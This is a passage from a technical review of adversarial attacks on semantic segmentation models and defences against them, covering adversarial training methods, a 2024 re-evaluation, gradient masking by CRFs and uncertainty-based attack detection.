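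$$R_T \le 1-A.$$

The Pascal VOC model of Croce and colleagues kept 71.7% of its pixels correct at 8/255. If their attacks found the worst perturbations, no targeted attack at that budget could match a target map that is wrong at every pixel on more than 28.3% of the pixels. A stronger untargeted attack would lower the model's measured accuracy and so raise that limit.

The guarantee shrinks when the target map changes only a share $c$ of the pixels. The attack can then succeed on at most

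$$\min\Big(1,\; \frac{1-A}{c}\Big)$$

of the pixels it tries to change. For the same model, that is 57% if the target changes half of the image, but 100% if it changes 28.3% or less. A pedestrian who covers 1% of a scene could vanish completely from the output of a model with this robust accuracy.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low even on attacked images. For $M$ training images, the aim is

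$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{n=1}^{M}\; \max_{\|\delta_n\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x_n+\delta_n,\, y_n).$$

Each training step runs an attack on the current model to approximate the inner maximum, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. Training with a $k$-step attack takes about $k+1$ times as much computation as ordinary training, so most methods use only a few attack steps. All four methods in the table train on untargeted attacks.

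| Method | Attack used in training | Steps | Budget | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT | PGD | 3 | 7.65/255 | half attacked, half clean |
| SegPGD training | SegPGD | 3 or 7 | 8/255 | half attacked, half clean |
| PIR-AT | PGD | 2 or 5 | 4/255 | all attacked |
| EroSeg-AT | EroSeg | 3 or 7 | 8/255 | attacked and clean |

Xu, Zhao and Jia (2020) introduced DDC-AT in *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation*. They reasoned that clean pixels whose labels flip easily are hard to learn alongside attacked ones. During training, an auxiliary branch of the network handles these pixels, while the main branch handles the other clean pixels and all the attacked ones. A third branch learns to predict which of the two should handle each pixel. As the model becomes harder to fool, nearly all pixels move to the main branch, and only that branch is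 used after training.

Xu and colleagues tested PSPNet models on Pascal VOC with six steps of PGD. The ordinary model kept an mIoU of 5.4%, a model trained on mixed batches without DDC-AT's extra branches kept 27.9%, and DDC-AT kept 33.8%. Running the attack for 10 or 20 steps changed these averages by no more than 2.5%, which suggested that six steps had already brought the models close to their lowest scores.

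The attack had not reached the worst perturbation. Croce and colleagues' SEA, an ensemble of 300-step attacks, left this kind of model with 0.2% of its pixels classified correctly at a perturbation size of 2/255, about a quarter of the size used in its training. An attack with a poor loss can level off long before it reaches the worst perturbation.

### The re-evaluation of 2024

Halmosi and colleagues ran ten untargeted attacks on 22 adversarially trained models and kept the most damaging result for each image. The table gives their results for PSPNet at a budget of about 8/255, before and after the attack.

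| Training | VOC accuracy | VOC mIoU | Cityscapes accuracy | Cityscapes mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.9% → 0.0% | 68.9% → 0.0% | 93.1% → 0.0% | 66.3% → 0.0% |
| DDC-AT | 91.4% → 0.0% | 67.5% → 0.0% | 92.8% → 0.0% | 63.9% → 0.0% |
| PGD, half attacked | 91.2% → 0.5% | 66.7% → 0.1% | 92.5% → 0.0% | 61.9% → 0.0% |
| SegPGD, half attacked | 88.2% → 0.2% | 51.6% → 0.0% | 91.8% → 0.0% | 59.7% → 0.0% |
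| PGD, all attacked | 79.3% → 39.3% | 24.3% → 5.4% | 83.8% → 51.5% | 32.7% → 16.4% |
| SegPGD, all attacked | 79.1% → 46.2% | 23.3% → 5.9% | 83.3% → 69.8% | 31.2% → 20.3% |

Every model trained on batches in which half the images were clean fell to almost zero mIoU under the strongest attacks, but a test with only one attack could easily have missed this. For a DeepLabV3 model trained with DDC-AT on Cityscapes, per-image mIoU ranged from 0.6% to 45.3% across the ten attacks, compared with 49.6% on clean images.

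The SegPGD result is a little less certain than the others because Halmosi and colleagues trained their own models, as the originals were not public. Gu and colleagues had reported that a model trained with seven steps reached 17.0% mIoU under a 100-step SegPGD attack at 8/255. Halmosi and colleagues appear to have trained with three steps, so their results don't show how robust the seven-step model was.

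Training only on attacked images gave models some real robustness but made them perform much worse on clean images. On Pascal VOC, much of the accuracy that remains under attack comes from background pixels. The last model in the table correctly labelled only 38.5% of non-background pixels on clean images and 9.1% under attack. Such a model would offer little protection against an attacker who wants to make objects disappear.

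### Starting from a robust classifier

PIR-AT, the method of Croce and colleagues, starts training a segmentation model with a backbone taken from an adversarially trained image classifier, rather than from the usual classifier trained on ordinary photographs. The table shows the accuracy of a UPerNet model on Pascal VOC under SEA, with every training image attacked.

| Backbone at the start | Attack steps | Passes through the data | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
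|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 93.4% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 92.9% | 86.7% | 50.2% | 9.3% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 93.1% | 86.5% | 44.1% | 4.6% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 91.9% | 86.7% | 65.3% | 22.0% |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 92.7% | 88.6% | 71.7% | 28.1% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 92.8% | 88.6% | 71.5% | 23.7% |

The first row shows that clean images in the batches are not the only thing that can ruin adversarial training. Two attack steps and 50 passes were too little for an ordinary backbone, even though every image was attacked. A robust backbone gave about the same result in 50 passes as an ordinary one in 300. (The saving leaves out the cost of making the classifier robust, which somebody else had already paid.)

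A robust backbone also helped on ADE20K. With five attack steps at 4/255, the same design kept 55.5% accuracy with a robust backbone and 52.2% with an ordinary one. At 8/255, it kept 26.4% and 24.5%, respectively.

Stronger attacks may not make for better training. Croce and colleagues tried their own attack losses in training and got no improvement over cross-entropy. They had expected this, because a loss that ignores badly misclassified pixels is useful to an attacker but does not train a model to correct them.

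Song and colleagues took the opposite view and built EroSeg-AT around their stronger attack. They compared it with training on PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and RP-PGD, using two architectures and two datasets. EroSeg-AT had the highest mIoU in all 24 comparisons under attack, but its lead over the next best method was only 0.5 to 1.8 points under 20-step PGD. It also preserved clean performance better. For example, a DeepLabV3 model for Pascal VOC scored 71.5% on clean images after seven-step EroSeg-AT and 65.8% after seven-step PGD training.

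EroSeg-AT's absolute scores may overstate its robustness. DDC-AT's DeepLabV3 model kept 39.9% mIoU under 10 steps of PGD but only 26.6% under 20, so the attack had not converged after 10 steps. EroSeg-AT also includes clean images in its loss, as did the methods whose robustness collapsed in 2024. Song and colleagues did not test it against a strong ensemble such as SEA or a targeted attack.

### Whether the protection carries over to targeted attacks

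The limited evidence suggests that training on untargeted attacks also helps against targeted ones. Rony and colleagues needed perturbations 2 to 3.5 times as large for DDC-AT as for an ordinary model of a different design, in both untargeted and targeted attacks. A PIR-AT model withstood the "grass" and "sky" targets of Croce and colleagues. Untargeted robustness should carry over in this case, because both targets are wrong for almost every pixel.

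Attacks that hide objects are harder to defend against. On Pascal VOC, Rony and colleagues' "background" target, which removes the objects and keeps everything else, needed a smaller perturbation on DDC-AT than the untargeted attack did. Halmosi and colleagues found that robust models tend to lose small objects first under untargeted attacks, which also supports this. A direct test would report how much of one chosen object survives and how much of the remaining label map stays intact, at the same perturbation budgets as the untargeted results.

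### Defences that mislead the attack

Some defences only make the attacker's gradient less useful. This is known as gradient masking, and the perturbations that fool the model still exist.

Arnab and colleagues found an accidental example in conditional random fields, or CRFs. A CRF is an added stage that encourages pixels to share a label if they are close together or similar in colour. They tested CRF-RNN, which is an FCN with a CRF attached, and found it markedly more robust than the plain FCN to both single-step and iterative untargeted attacks.

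Arnab and colleagues found that the robustness of a model with a conditional random field (CRF) rose with the model's confidence. It did not rise when they increased the CRF's smoothing, which counts against the explanation that the CRF helps by smoothing away the scattered errors a perturbation causes. The average probability of the predicted class was 99.1% with the CRF and 95.2% without it. At a correctly classified pixel with these probabilities, the untargeted cross-entropy gradient would be about a fifth as strong with the CRF as without it.

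Two further experiments showed that CRF-RNN's apparent gain in robustness over the plain FCN was not real. Single-step perturbations computed on the plain FCN damaged CRF-RNN more than those computed on CRF-RNN itself. When the attack pushed each pixel toward its least likely class, the two networks hardly differed in robustness, because the targeted gradient stays strong however confident the model is in the true class.

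The least likely class is almost always wrong, so this attack is also an attempt to make every pixel wrong. If the CRF had really made labels harder to change, it should have helped here too. DeepLab v2, where the CRF is a separate step after the network, gave the same pattern. (The discussion in the paper states at one point that CRFs give no robustness to untargeted attacks, which contradicts its results and is probably a slip for "targeted".)

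Random changes to the input can also weaken a targeted attack. Arnab and colleagues attacked a version of DeepLab v2 on Pascal VOC with the least likely class as the target and a budget of 8 levels, which left an mIoU of 15.5%. Recompressing the attacked image as a JPEG of random quality raised this to 47.7%, and blurring it by a random amount raised it to 43.5%. When they adapted the attack to each defence by averaging the gradient over ten random versions of the image at each step, the scores dropped to 19.7% and 18.4%, so most of the apparent protection had depended on the attacker not knowing about the defence.

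### Detecting an attack from the model's uncertainty

A detector is meant to recognise attacked images without changing the model. Targeted attacks should be harder to detect, because their output can look normal, for example when only one pedestrian is missing from a scene. An untargeted attack may make the model label a street scene as a patchwork of unrelated classes or entirely as road, which anyone looking at the output would notice.

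In *Uncertainty-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, Maag and Fischer expected targeted maps of this kind to be harder to detect, but their detector uses uncertainty rather than the shapes in the label map. It averages three measures over all pixels: the entropy of the class probabilities, one minus the highest probability, and a measure based on the gap between the two highest. It also uses the mean probability of each class, for a total of 22 numbers per Cityscapes image.

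Four methods use these numbers to classify an image as clean or attacked. The simplest puts a threshold on the mean entropy. Two others learn what clean images look like and flag outliers. The fourth is a logistic regression trained on clean images and on one weak attack, which pulls pixels toward the least likely class with a budget of 2 levels. The tests use other attacks or larger budgets. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* extends the work to five Cityscapes models and adds a small neural network that takes the whole entropy map as input.

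The table combines the findings of the two papers. Accuracy is the share of images that the detector classifies correctly. AuROC is the chance, in per cent, that the detector ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 50 is no better than guessing.

| Attack | Uncertainty in the output | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, one step | pattern still similar to the clean image | weaker at small budgets |
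| Untargeted, iterative | low, except along the borders between regions | comparatively poor, although the attack is strong |
| Least likely class, iterative | the highest of these attacks | accuracy above 80% on all models in the 2023 paper |
| Another street scene | higher in the background, low on road and cars | better for ALMA prox and Dense Adversary Generation than for PGD |
| One class deleted | higher in the background, low on road and cars | accuracy up to 96.9%; AuROC of 80 to 100 on DeepLabV3+ |

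These results contradict the expectation that targeted attacks are harder to detect, at least for this kind of detector. The 96.9% is for an attack that deletes pedestrians and leaves only about 15% of the pixels wrong. The iterative untargeted attack was the hardest to detect, although a person would probably reject its output at a glance. It often produces a few large regions where the model's confidence is very high, so the mean entropy can fall below that of a clean image. A detector that has learned to associate attacks with high uncertainty may then classify the image as clean.

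The point at which an attack stops seems to matter as much as its aim. ALMA prox searches for the smallest sufficient perturbation, and Dense Adversary Generation stops working on a pixel once its label has changed. Both leave many pixels close to the boundary between two classes, where entropy is high. PGD continues for a set number of steps, which makes the model more confident in the false labels. An attacker who minimises the perturbation may therefore make the attack easier to detect.

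Comparing the aims is not entirely fair, because the budgets differ. In the 2023 paper, the attack that deletes pedestrians could change each colour value by up to 25.5 levels, while the untargeted attacks could change it by at most 16. One of the three deletion attacks in the 2024 paper uses a universal perturbation, which Metzen and colleagues found to damage the background far more than perturbations made for a single image. The other two attack each image separately, but they use Dense Adversary Generation, which probably leaves many of the false labels uncertain. A deletion attack made for one image, with a small budget and confident false labels, might be much harder to detect.

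Detection accuracy averaged 89.4% across all attacks and models in the 2024 paper. That figure uses the best of 40 thresholds for each case, chosen with knowledge of the results, so a detector with a fixed threshold would probably do worse. Detection was also less successful on the two transformer models, which were harder to attack. The stricter measure in these papers is the share of attacks caught when 5% of clean images raise a false alarm. Even that is lenient for a car, because at 30 frames per second it allows 90 false alarms a minute.

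Both papers assume that the attacker does not know about the detector or does not try to fool it. An attacker trying to fool it could add a term to the loss that keeps the mean entropy near its value on the clean image. A targeted attack would need only a modest change, since raising the probability of the chosen class already lowers the entropy once that class is the most probable. The random JPEG compression and blurring that Arnab and colleagues tested lost most of their effect when the attack took them into account, and an uncertainty detector also needs to be tested against attacks that take it into account.
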